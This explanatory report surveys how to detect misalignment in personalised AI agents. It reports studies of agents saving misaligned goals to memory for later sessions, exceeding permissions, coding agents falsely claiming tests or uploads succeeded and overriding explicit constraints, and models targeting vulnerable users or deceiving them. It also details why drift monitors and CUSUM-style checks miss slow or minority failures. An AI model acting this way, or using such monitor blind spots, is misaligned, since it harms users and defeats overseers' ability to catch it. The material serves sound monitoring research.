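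### Goals that pass from one session to the next

An agent's memory can carry goals as well as facts into later sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that could not yet act on a misaligned goal would save it to memory for a later session to carry out. The test involved no outside attacker.

The experiment had two sessions. In the first, a system prompt induced the misalignment, but the agent lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it. The second session began with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, in a setting where the action was possible. Only the agent's memory carried over from the first session. A run counted as a success if the agent recorded the misaligned goal in the first session and carried it out in the second. In one of the 20 scenarios, a user had dictated an email and asked the agent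 to send it exactly as written, and the misaligned action was to send a softened version.

The researchers tested 11 models on the scenarios, replaying each combination of model and scenario eight times, though one model's provider blocked most of its scenarios. Every model passed a goal on in at least one scenario. A combination counted if at least one of its eight replays succeeded, so the paper claims only that the effect exists, not that it is common. If an agent passed a goal on in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing it at least once in eight runs would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

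The paper also reports that 58% of runs succeeded when the first prompt stated the goal, and 18% when it described only the agent's values. These figures are not estimates for agents in use either, because the researchers had searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour. In control runs without such prompts, the agents never pursued the misaligned goals. The experiment therefore does not measure how often an ordinary agent would form such a goal.

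It does show that a problem can outlast the session in which it began. In some cases the goal still took effect after 100 unrelated sessions, although in others the agent recognised the note as suspicious in a later session and the effect stopped. Replacing the model did not reliably help, since half of the tested replacements followed the inherited goal at least as often as the original model. Checks on the memory did not fully stop the effect. This is difficult for an observer to trace because the harmful action and its cause may be in records made months apart.

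Das and colleagues compare their experiment with an incident in July 2026, when agents in separate cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI left notes that later agents read and built on. Nobody had planned that exchange, so it shows that agents can build on each other's notes outside an experiment designed to make this happen. However, those agents were not working for individual users.

### Permissions that widen step by step

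Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a user whose company payment account is unavailable. She tells her travel agent to use her personal card "this time" and plans to claim the money back. On the next trip the agent proposes the same card, and she accepts because it is convenient. After several trips, she routinely pays in advance for her employer, although she never decided to make this the routine. Robb, a real user, made a similar change in one step when he chose "allow always" for a message containing his address.

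New permissions also combine with old ones, though users usually approve them one at a time. Four permissions make six possible pairs, and ten make 45. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of actions that are each authorised but together go beyond what the user intended to allow. Chu discusses this mainly as something an attacker could exploit, but Shane Mac's leak, which took two permissions, had the same structure and involved no attacker.

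The logs would show fewer requests for approval and no unauthorised actions, just as they would if the agent had learned its user's wishes perfectly. Robb's and Mac's experiences show that widening and combined permissions cause trouble for real users, but two cases that reached the press are not enough to establish how often this happens.

### A new model under an old configuration

When a company replaces the model behind its agents, every user's instructions, memory and permissions stay in place. Jain and colleagues tested part of this change by collecting the students' conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini and then running other models on them.

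Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic advice in 30% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 61%, so a static test would favour Gemini. Adding the estimated effect of a memory profile raises Gemini to about 75% and leaves Llama near 61%, which reverses the order. These figures suggest that a company could easily choose the wrong replacement if it relied on a static test. The calculation is rough because the estimates come from a statistical model and have some uncertainty, but the 45-point rise for Gemini is too large to ignore.

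The effects of an update should be easier to detect than those of slow changes in memory, because an update changes many agents on a known date. But if half the agents begin to ask for approval more often and the other half less often, the average number of requests may stay the same even though many users now have a reckless agent. Detecting a change that affects only a small group of users takes more data than detecting one that affects all of them.

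### Users who change their habits or goals

An agent can become misaligned even if its behaviour doesn't change. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, a user tells the agent that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent saves this as a rule and keeps applying it even after a short journey to the airport comes to matter more to her than the money. Its traces look the same as before, but the standard for judging them has changed.

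Users also check less as they grow more confident, like the SpaceXAI employee who no longer looks at the results of a workflow he taught to Grok Bot. This makes the number of corrections a poor measure of an agent's quality. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in four of every 100 tasks, and its user checks every task and corrects all four. If the mistakes later double to eight but she checks only half the tasks, she will still make about four corrections, and a company that counts corrections would miss the increase in mistakes.

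The agent may also influence the user's judgement. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) discusses a mathematical model and simulation in which even an ideally rational user can gradually come to believe something false. It calls the drift that remains under these ideal conditions structural drift. Jain and colleagues cite a real-life anecdote, a *New York Times* report about a ChatGPT user who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Such a user may approve of everything the agent does, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent is serving him well.

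### What simulations assume about the speed of drift

Chu cites an estimate from another team's simulations that an agent's behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions with its environment. At 20 interactions a day, that would take 50 days. Chu treats the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate that may not match real deployments.

The simulations model drift as diffusion, the process by which many small random pushes spread particles through a liquid. In the simplest version, each interaction shifts the agent's behaviour by a random amount with variance σ². If the shifts are independent and nothing pulls the agent back, their total has a variance of nσ² after n interactions, so the agent's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of n. If the variance of each shift were four times as large, the agent would typically drift as far in 250 interactions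 as it otherwise would in 1,000.

If feedback from the user removed 1% of the accumulated shift at each interaction, the variance would level off at about 50σ². The agent's typical distance from its starting point would then stay below a quarter of what an uncorrected agent reaches in 1,000 interactions. If interactions instead pushed the agent in a consistent direction, it would drift faster than forecast, with the distance growing in proportion to n. Jain and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a consistent direction, since the significant changes in agreement they found were increases.

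*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 multi-agent business workflows. Its drift index combined 12 measures, such as consistency of answers and choice of tools, using weights that Rath chose. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as the baseline. The index fell below 0.85, Rath's threshold for detectable drift, after a median of 73 interactions. Agents that drifted further completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable agents.

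These numbers follow from the design of the simulation, and different weights or a different cut-off would change them. The index needs a window of 50 interactions, and a quarter of the detections came by the 52nd, so the length of the window may explain much of the apparent speed. The index also treats the first 20 interactions as ideal, so a personalised agent that spent its first week learning its owner's preferences would score worse for having learned them.

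In Rath's simulation, regularly summarising an agent's history reduced drift by 51.9%, whereas Lam and colleagues identify repeated summarising as a cause of drift. Both effects are plausible, because a summary removes clutter but can also remove the condition that made an instruction sensible. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run real agents for months with known preferences, summarising the memories of some and leaving the others intact.

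## How much data it takes to find failures that affect few users

A company that runs a million personalised agents can estimate their overall failure rate within an hour, if it can recognise failures. Finding out whether one agent is failing can take months or years, because most of the evidence comes from that agent's own tasks. Failures confined to a small group of users are also easy to miss, because they barely change the overall rate.

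### What an average hides

Suppose 2% of users have agents that fail on 10% of tasks, while everyone else's agents fail on 0.1%. If all users assign equally many tasks, the fleet's failure rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%

A fleet in which every agent failed on 0.3% of tasks would have almost the same average failure rate. At 200 tasks a month, each user would see a failure about every seven weeks. In the first fleet, the worst-affected 2% of users each see 20 failures a month, and they account for two thirds of all failures.

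The average can improve even while the worst-off users do worse. If an update halves the failure rate for the 98% but raises it from 10% to 12% for the other 2%, the fleet's rate falls to 0.289%. If instead there is no update and half of the badly served users leave, the fleet's rate falls to 0.2%, although no agent has improved. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) warns that users who fail silently leave first, so a company cannot count missing outcomes as successes.

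Medical researchers call the same problem hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an imaging model whose high overall accuracy hides its consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive kind of cancer. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes an automated pipeline that mixed up clients whose records were nearly identical. Every later step passed its own checks, and overall accuracy did not change because the error affected only clients with ambiguous records. The error took several days to find. Pandey gives no figures for that case, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, accuracy stays flat while the variety of outputs collapses, but Pandey had set the accuracy to stay flat.

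Counting failures per user would expose the 2% quickly. In the uniform fleet, about one user in 2,500 would have five or more failures in a month, compared with one in 50 in the uneven fleet. But the count only works if the company knows which tasks failed, and users often don't report failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot interactions and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures.

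Some users are also more likely than others to stay silent about failures. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least practised users, compared with 22.1% among highly practised ones. Highly practised users had a higher overall failure rate, 64% against 24%. The rate of visible failures was therefore about 50% for highly practised users and 3.5% for the least practised. A company that relied on users' reactions would think failures were about 14 times as common among highly practised users, when they were less than three times as common.

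Ren and Ahn measured how failures were distributed among users of SharpInsight, their team's business-analysis agent. During the study, 1,136 people made 8,537 requests. The agent failed to deliver on 3.6% of requests, in 5.6% of sessions and for 10.3% of users. If everyone had made the average 7.5 requests and failures had occurred at random, about 24% of users would have experienced one. The actual share is lower partly because heavy users make many of the requests, and perhaps also because failures recur for the same people.

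### Models that single out vulnerable users

Failures can affect users unevenly by accident, as when a few users happen to combine two permissions badly, but training can also cause this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered the users, a second model produced their ratings, and the researchers trained the first model to give more answers like those that scored well.

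In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave the chatbot high ratings for sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, gave it high ratings for encouraging them. Background text about each user hinted at which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

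The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these standard tests did not detect the behaviour. Adding safety examples improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

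Spot checks can't reliably replace those tests. If a model mistreats 2% of users and a reviewer reads one conversation from each of 100 random users, the sample will include only two mistreated users on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small by 2026 standards, and no real users took part. The researchers also assumed that a company trains directly on users' ratings. Their experiments show that such training can create a hidden minority of badly treated users, but not how often this has happened.

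Later work found that newer models exploit vulnerable people without special training if their instructions give them a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline's hidden instructions were to promote the voucher, the model recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as the reason.

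To check that models were responding to the vulnerability, the researchers compared each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across nine open models, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned financial strain than when they stated the opposite, and 6.7 points higher for emotional distress. Models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option.

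Twelve of the 15 models used distress or financial strain in this way. The researchers trained detectors to recognise exploitative replies, and these were 79% accurate on test sets where half the replies were exploitative. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Customers in this study had to mention their troubles, whereas a personalised agent may already have them in memory.

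### A rate from 1.5 million real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for a related harm in 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the chatbot might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from none to severe.

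About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, counting moderate cases as well as severe ones. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

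The potential for harm varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, so an overall average mostly reflects conversations with little potential for harm.

For privacy reasons, the researchers did not link conversations from the same user. The 1,140 severe conversations might therefore come from 1,140 people with one each or from about 100 people with eleven each. Anyone trying to help would need to know which, because people with eleven severe conversations would be in much more serious trouble.

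Grading errors matter when failures are this rare. Opus's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but if Opus wrongly graded one conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce 750 of the 1,140 cases. The count could also be too low, because the first screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues do not claim high precision, and they say their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. The study covered conversations with a chatbot, so it gives no failure rate for agents that act through tools.

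User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential. Training on such ratings would reward the behaviour, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

### What a clean record proves

A user whose agent has never failed might want to know how safe that makes it. Suppose each task fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n tasks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

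(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A user who gives the agent 200 tasks a month can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1.5% after one month without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tasks, or 15 months. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tasks, or 150 months, which is longer than anyone is likely to keep the same agent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out the same rate takes even more tasks.

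A user can discover a very bad agent much sooner. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks, its chance of completing 30 tasks without a failure is about 4%. But a user's own experience cannot rule out rare, serious failures. An agent that posts its owner's bank balances to colleagues once in 10,000 tasks would most likely work for years before doing so.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If users notice only a fraction r of them, the bound rises to 3/(r × n). In Potts and Sudhof's data, 21% of failures were visible. At that rate, the 150 months would become about 60 years, and the agent would have to go that long without drifting.

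A fleet of a million agents with the same workload completes 30,000 tasks in about six and a half minutes. But checking those tasks only bounds the average failure rate across the fleet, which could be very low even if one agent failed constantly. To find bad agents, the company has to apply the rule to users instead of tasks. If it examines 300 randomly chosen agents thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, it can conclude that no more than about 1% of its agents are bad, which could still mean about 10,000 users with bad agents.

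### Borrowing evidence from similar users

Together, 150 similar users produce 30,000 tasks in a month. If their agents all failed at the same rate, one month without failures across the group would be as much evidence about each agent as 150 months without failures from that agent alone. Because the agents differ, statisticians use a hierarchical model, which gives each user's agent its own failure rate but assumes that the rates within a group follow a common distribution.

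In a standard version, the rates follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. If user i's agent has failed x_i times in n_i tasks, the estimate of its failure rate is

(a + x_i) ÷ (a + b + n_i)

This amounts to adding a + b imaginary tasks, a of them failures, to the user's real record. The estimate stays close to the group's average, a ÷ (a + b), when the record is short, and moves towards the user's own failure rate as the record grows.

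For a group with an average failure rate of 0.3%, we can set a to 3 and b to 997. A user with no failures in 200 tasks then gets an estimate of 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25%, which is more sensible than zero. A user with two failures in 20 tasks has an observed rate of 10%, but her estimate is 5 ÷ 1,020, or 0.49%, which amounts to treating most of her failures as bad luck.

In the fleet where 2% of agents fail on 10% of tasks, that would be a serious mistake. A bad agent is about 1,500 times as likely as a good one to fail twice in 20 tasks. Bad agents are rare, but the odds that hers is one are still about 31 to 1, so a model that allowed for two kinds of agent would give a probability of 97%.

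By setting a + b to 1,000, the company assumed that nearly all rates lie close to 0.3%, which is false in this fleet. If it had matched a and b to the actual spread of rates, a + b would have been about 14 and the woman's estimate nearly 6%. Pooling therefore helps most when the agents are alike, and it can hide exceptions in a varied fleet.

The model also assumes that, before looking at the results, the company has no reason to expect one agent in the group to be worse than another. The company could make this more plausible by grouping agents by permissions, connected accounts and kinds of task. Grouping them by their free-text memory is as hard as sorting that memory into test categories. Narrower groups make the assumption more plausible but leave less data in each group. Minimum group sizes that protect privacy also limit how narrow the groups can be.

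A company also has to account for tasks from the same user being related. Ren and Ahn split SharpInsight's users into two random halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Because the splits were random, any difference a test flagged was a false alarm. A test that treated each request as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Checking seven measures explains part of this, since seven independent measures would produce a false alarm in about 28% of splits anyway. The figure fell to 4.5% with a test that allowed for related requests and used thresholds calibrated on other splits.

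The more careful test was less sensitive. With 1,136 users in total, the smallest rise in the failure rate it could detect 80% of the time was 3.2 percentage points, which would nearly double SharpInsight's rate of 3.6%.

### Detecting a change with CUSUM

An agent may become less reliable over time, and an average over its whole record would then understate its current failure rate. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed to detect such a change as results come in.

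Suppose an agent normally fails on 1% of tasks, and its owner wants to know if that rises to 5%. After each task, the method compares how likely the result would be at the two rates, and adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running score:

- Failure: ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = +1.609
- Success: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = −0.041

The score never goes below zero. Otherwise a long run of successes could push it so low that the agent could fail many times before it climbed back to zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

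While the agent fails on 1% of tasks, the score falls by 0.025 per task on average, so it stays near zero. After a change to 5%, it rises by about 0.0413 per task:

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.0413

Reaching a threshold of 13.8 then takes about 335 tasks, or 17 days at 20 tasks a day. The agent will have failed about 17 times by then. A user who assigns 200 tasks a month would wait 50 days.

The threshold of 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) explains that CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test with every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test reaches the threshold. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 13.8, so false alarms are at least a million tasks apart on average. A million users with 20 tasks a day produce 20 million tasks a day,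 so there would be up to about 20 false alarms a day.

Other thresholds give different combinations of delay and false alarms for the same fleet:

| Threshold | Tasks to detect a rise from 1% to 5% | Days at 20 tasks a day | Most false alarms a day across a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 167 | 8 | 20,000 |
| 9.2 | 223 | 11 | 2,000 |
| 13.8 | 335 | 17 | 20 |
| 18.4 | 446 | 22 | 0.2 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds less than three days to the detection delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work in statistics, recounts his 1971 proof that, under the same assumptions, no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when false alarms have to be very rare.

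Those assumptions are hard to satisfy for a personalised agent. One is that the company knows roughly how large the change will be. With the scores above, 39 successes cancel one failure, so the score climbs only if the agent fails more than once in 40 tasks. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the score would still tend to fall. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on agents that reuse stored reasoning, cites an earlier observation that a wrongly specified CUSUM can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm.

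The company also has to know the agent's normal failure rate. If an agent had always failed on 3% of tasks, a CUSUM that assumed 1% would raise a false alarm after about 1,670 tasks. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes around 1,500 tasks, or 76 days at 20 a day, and the agent may already be drifting during that time. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues more broadly that classical methods need a known or simple description of normal behaviour, which is impractical for the text that generative AI takes in and produces.

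Detectors tuned on one model can work badly on another, so a company that replaced its model could find that its detectors no longer worked. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned its detectors on GPT-4o-mini and then used them unchanged on Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM detected the drift in six of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and in only one of 18 with Gemma. A simpler rule, which compared a different signal with a baseline, raised an alarm in 11 of the drifting conversations with Llama and 16 of those with Gemma. But it also raised false alarms in six of the 12 stable conversations with Llama and three of the 12 with Gemma.

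CUSUM also requires knowing whether each task failed. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) avoids this by applying CUSUM to a measure of how surprising an agent's behaviour is compared with successful runs. This needs no examples of failure, but a personalised agent's behaviour may be surprising because its user has asked for something new.

For rarer failures, an individual agent produces too little data even when all the assumptions hold. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 with the same threshold would take about 9,800 tasks, or 16 months at 20 tasks a day. A shared score for many agents would detect a change much sooner if all of them changed together, as they might when the company replaces their model. At the same rate, a thousand agents would complete the 335 tasks needed to detect a rise from 1% to 5% in 24 minutes. But if only 2% of the agents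 went from 1% to 5%, the group's rate would rise to 1.08%, and its score would never build up.

### Thresholds that adapt to the agent

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed baseline can go out of date when agents learn or drift. An adaptive threshold deals with this by comparing an agent with its own recent behaviour.

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposed a method that combines about 15 measurements into five scores, for qualities such as efficiency and safety. For each score S, it keeps a moving average θ that gives recent values more weight:

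θ(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)θ(t − 1)

It raises an alarm when S moves too far from θ, relative to its recent variation. A second check looks for unusual combinations, such as a sudden gain in efficiency with a loss of safety. Shukla reports that, compared with fixed thresholds, the method cut the average time to detect an agent straying from its goal from 12.3 seconds to 5.6 seconds, and the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.9%.

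These results come from ten runs of simulated workflows into which Shukla inserted the faults. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real workplace assistant, and two people labelled the anomalies among them, but the results section gives no separate figures for that data. The paper is also inconsistent, because its text gives the gain over fixed thresholds as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the different faults, but its figures for goal drift differ by 6.7 seconds. These results are weak evidence that the method would work on a fleet of personalised agents.

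Slow changes pose a more basic difficulty, because the moving average follows the score. If the score rises by a small amount δ at every step, the gap between the score and the average settles at δ(1 − λ)/λ. With Shukla's default of λ = 0.25, the gap is 3δ, however far the score has risen. If δ is a hundredth of the score's normal variation, then after 1,000 steps the score has risen by ten times that variation, but the gap is only 3% of the normal variation and no alarm sounds. Shukla reports good results on gradual drift, but in simulations where detection took seconds, not on an agent that changes over months.

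Comparing the agent with a fixed record of its early behaviour would catch the slow change, but it would also count useful learning as drift, as Rath's index did.

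## Deciding what the user wanted

Every failure rate in the previous section depends on somebody being able to tell a failed task from a successful one. For a personalised agent, this often requires knowing what a particular user would have accepted, and the company has only indirect evidence of that. For instance, nobody could tell from Matt Robb's logs what he thought he was allowing.

### Knowledge that only the user has

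The economist Friedrich Hayek described a similar problem in a dispute about central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no planning board could run an economy well, because the facts it would need are always scattered among individuals, in pieces that often contradict each other. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Individuals also have different aims, and only they know how much each aim matters to them.

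Hayek did not think better statistics would help. Compiling a statistic means treating unlike things as alike, and the differences this ignores may be the ones that matter for a decision. A tester who sorts users' memories into categories has the same problem. Hayek concluded that planners should leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

AI agents now make some decisions for their users. In a 2026 paper, Kiesling, McDavid and Chassin argue that this does not solve Hayek's knowledge problem but moves it into the relationship between the agent and its user. On her blog, Knowledge Problem, Kiesling gives the example of a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. The family wakes to a lower bill and no clear idea of what the agent did. The settings capture some of what they know about their own comfort, and the model inferred some more. The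 rest emerges only when they see a result and object to it.

People also discover what they want by seeing results. A family may learn that it minds a cold bathroom at six in the morning only after an agent has turned down the heating to save money. If so, no questionnaire at set-up, however long, could give the company a complete standard for judging the agent.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that AI can turn local knowledge into data that a central office can store and copy. Software digitises old records, and models extract know-how from transcripts of experts at work. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its sales data.

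Their formal model has a headquarters and two local managers. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave them, the business does better when they own the assets that the knowledge concerns. Once the knowledge can travel, central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which directing the assets jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, joint direction would have to make the effort at least 60% more valuable.

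Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume in their model that no knowledge is lost in transfer, which is doubtful for a person's wishes. They accept that machines may always struggle to learn preferences perfectly, especially idiosyncratic ones, but they expect the gap to shrink.

Judging an agent is also harder than predicting what a customer will usually buy, because an agent's failures can be rare. Suppose an agent fails on one task in 1,000, and the company is wrong about what the user wanted on one task in 100. The company would make about ten wrong judgements for every real failure. If it relied on the agent's own memory to work out what the user wanted, its judgements would repeat the agent's mistakes, such as missing a condition the user had set because a summary left it out.

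### How each kind of evidence misleads

A company can look for a user's wishes in several places, and each has its own bias.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | What the user thought to ask for | They omit what seemed obvious and can outlast their reasons |
| Permissions | What the user allowed the software to do | The user may not have understood the choice |
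| Corrections and reversals | That the user disliked a result | They depend on the user checking, and some reflect a change of mind |
| Ratings | How the result seemed at the time | People reward flattery and can't rate a harm they haven't noticed |
| Silence | Very little | Contented users and unaware users look the same |
| Interviews | The user's reasons, and reactions to unnoticed actions | Hindsight and trust in the agent colour the answers |

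Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with observed choices. Participants in an online experiment described their attitude to risk in a prompt and also chose between pairs of lotteries. On average, an AI agent predicted people better from their choices than from their prompts. This is a reason to trust behaviour over words when the options are simple and fully visible. But Robb's choice to click "allow always" was a poor guide to his wishes because he had misunderstood what he was choosing.

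Ratings can be least reliable where a company most needs them. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of potentially harmful conversations. Long use can also make a model more agreeable, so ratings could rise while the agent gets worse.

Silence is easy to misread because most tasks end in it. Shane Mac had no complaint about his agent until an employee spoke up. A company can find out what silence conceals by questioning a random sample of silent users. Suppose users correct 100 of 10,000 tasks. The company then shows users what happened in 500 of the other 9,900, and they say they would have refused 15 of them, or 3%. The estimated number of hidden failures is

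0.03 × 9,900 = 297

Corrections would then have revealed only about a quarter of the 397 failures. Because the sample is small, the true number of hidden failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 450, but even 150 is more than the number of corrections.

A user who knows that a purchase went wrong will probably say she would never have agreed to it. An interviewer should therefore describe the proposed action, ask whether she would have agreed to it, and reveal the outcome only after she answers.

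### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Programmers often argue with their agents in writing, which leaves a good record of what they wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. In about 12,200 sessions, the agent worked alongside the programmer in a code editor. In the rest, it ran from a command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs.

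The researchers counted an episode as misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. It proposed 29,896 episodes, each with quotations as evidence. In an early sample, the model sometimes flagged behaviour as bad practice even though the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. The researchers therefore had it check every episode against the quoted evidence in a second pass, which left 16,118. Two experts confirmed 93% of a random sample of 200.

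The table gives the share of episodes that took each form. One episode could take several forms, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer meant | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
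| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

One agent turned a small change to a database column into a full migration that the developer had ruled out. Others said that tests or uploads had succeeded when the developer's next message showed otherwise. Misreadings often began with a gap in the request. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

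Not all of this is misalignment in the sense used here. The faulty code and malformed commands are errors, because a more skilled agent with the same aim would have avoided them. Unrequested changes and false claims of success are better candidates for misalignment. Broken constraints are too, unless the agent had lost track of the instruction.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are rough, because the model's severity grades matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample. In 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. This gap is partly due to the method, since developers would usually not complain about a mistake the agent had quietly fixed,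 so it would not be counted.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell by roughly 0.008 a month on the fitted trend. Part of the fall may come from a shift towards the command line, where there were 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors. Broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes in both settings. Misreported work also made up a growing share overall, but the rise was not statistically significant in either setting alone.

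Developers who delegate long jobs on the command line see less of the work, so the lower rate there does not show that agents behaved better. Among command-line episodes that caused damage, 7.8% affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.6% for editors. The logs also miss developers who fixed the code by hand without comment, and they come from developers who chose to make their sessions public. Tang and colleagues warn that developers who review constantly are unlikely to keep pace as agents move into the background. If a dot does research all night and its owner never reads the result, a search for the owner's objections will find none, even if the dot misbehaved.

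### Model judges in place of users

If users aren't watching, a company can use a model to judge for them. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested how closely such judgements match people's. They took 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users and paid annotators to judge each stage of personalisation: inferring facts about a user, choosing which facts matter for a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

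The annotators first made 5,949 judgements of facts that a model had inferred. The share of facts with problems was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for the artificial ones that researchers often use. Usually the model had generalised too far, for instance by deciding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. It also concluded that a user had five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. A standard built on such facts would contain these errors from the start.

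Zhang and colleagues then collected 11,919 judgements of whether a given fact should influence the answer to a given request. Each annotator answered yes about 20% of the time, while the five models tested answered yes 40% to 60% of the time. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.43 between annotators, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between a model and a person. A company that took the majority view of five models would therefore get consistent answers that often differ from people's.

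Training on human judgements helped. It raised one small model's precision from 27% to 61%, although its recall fell from 94% to 67%.

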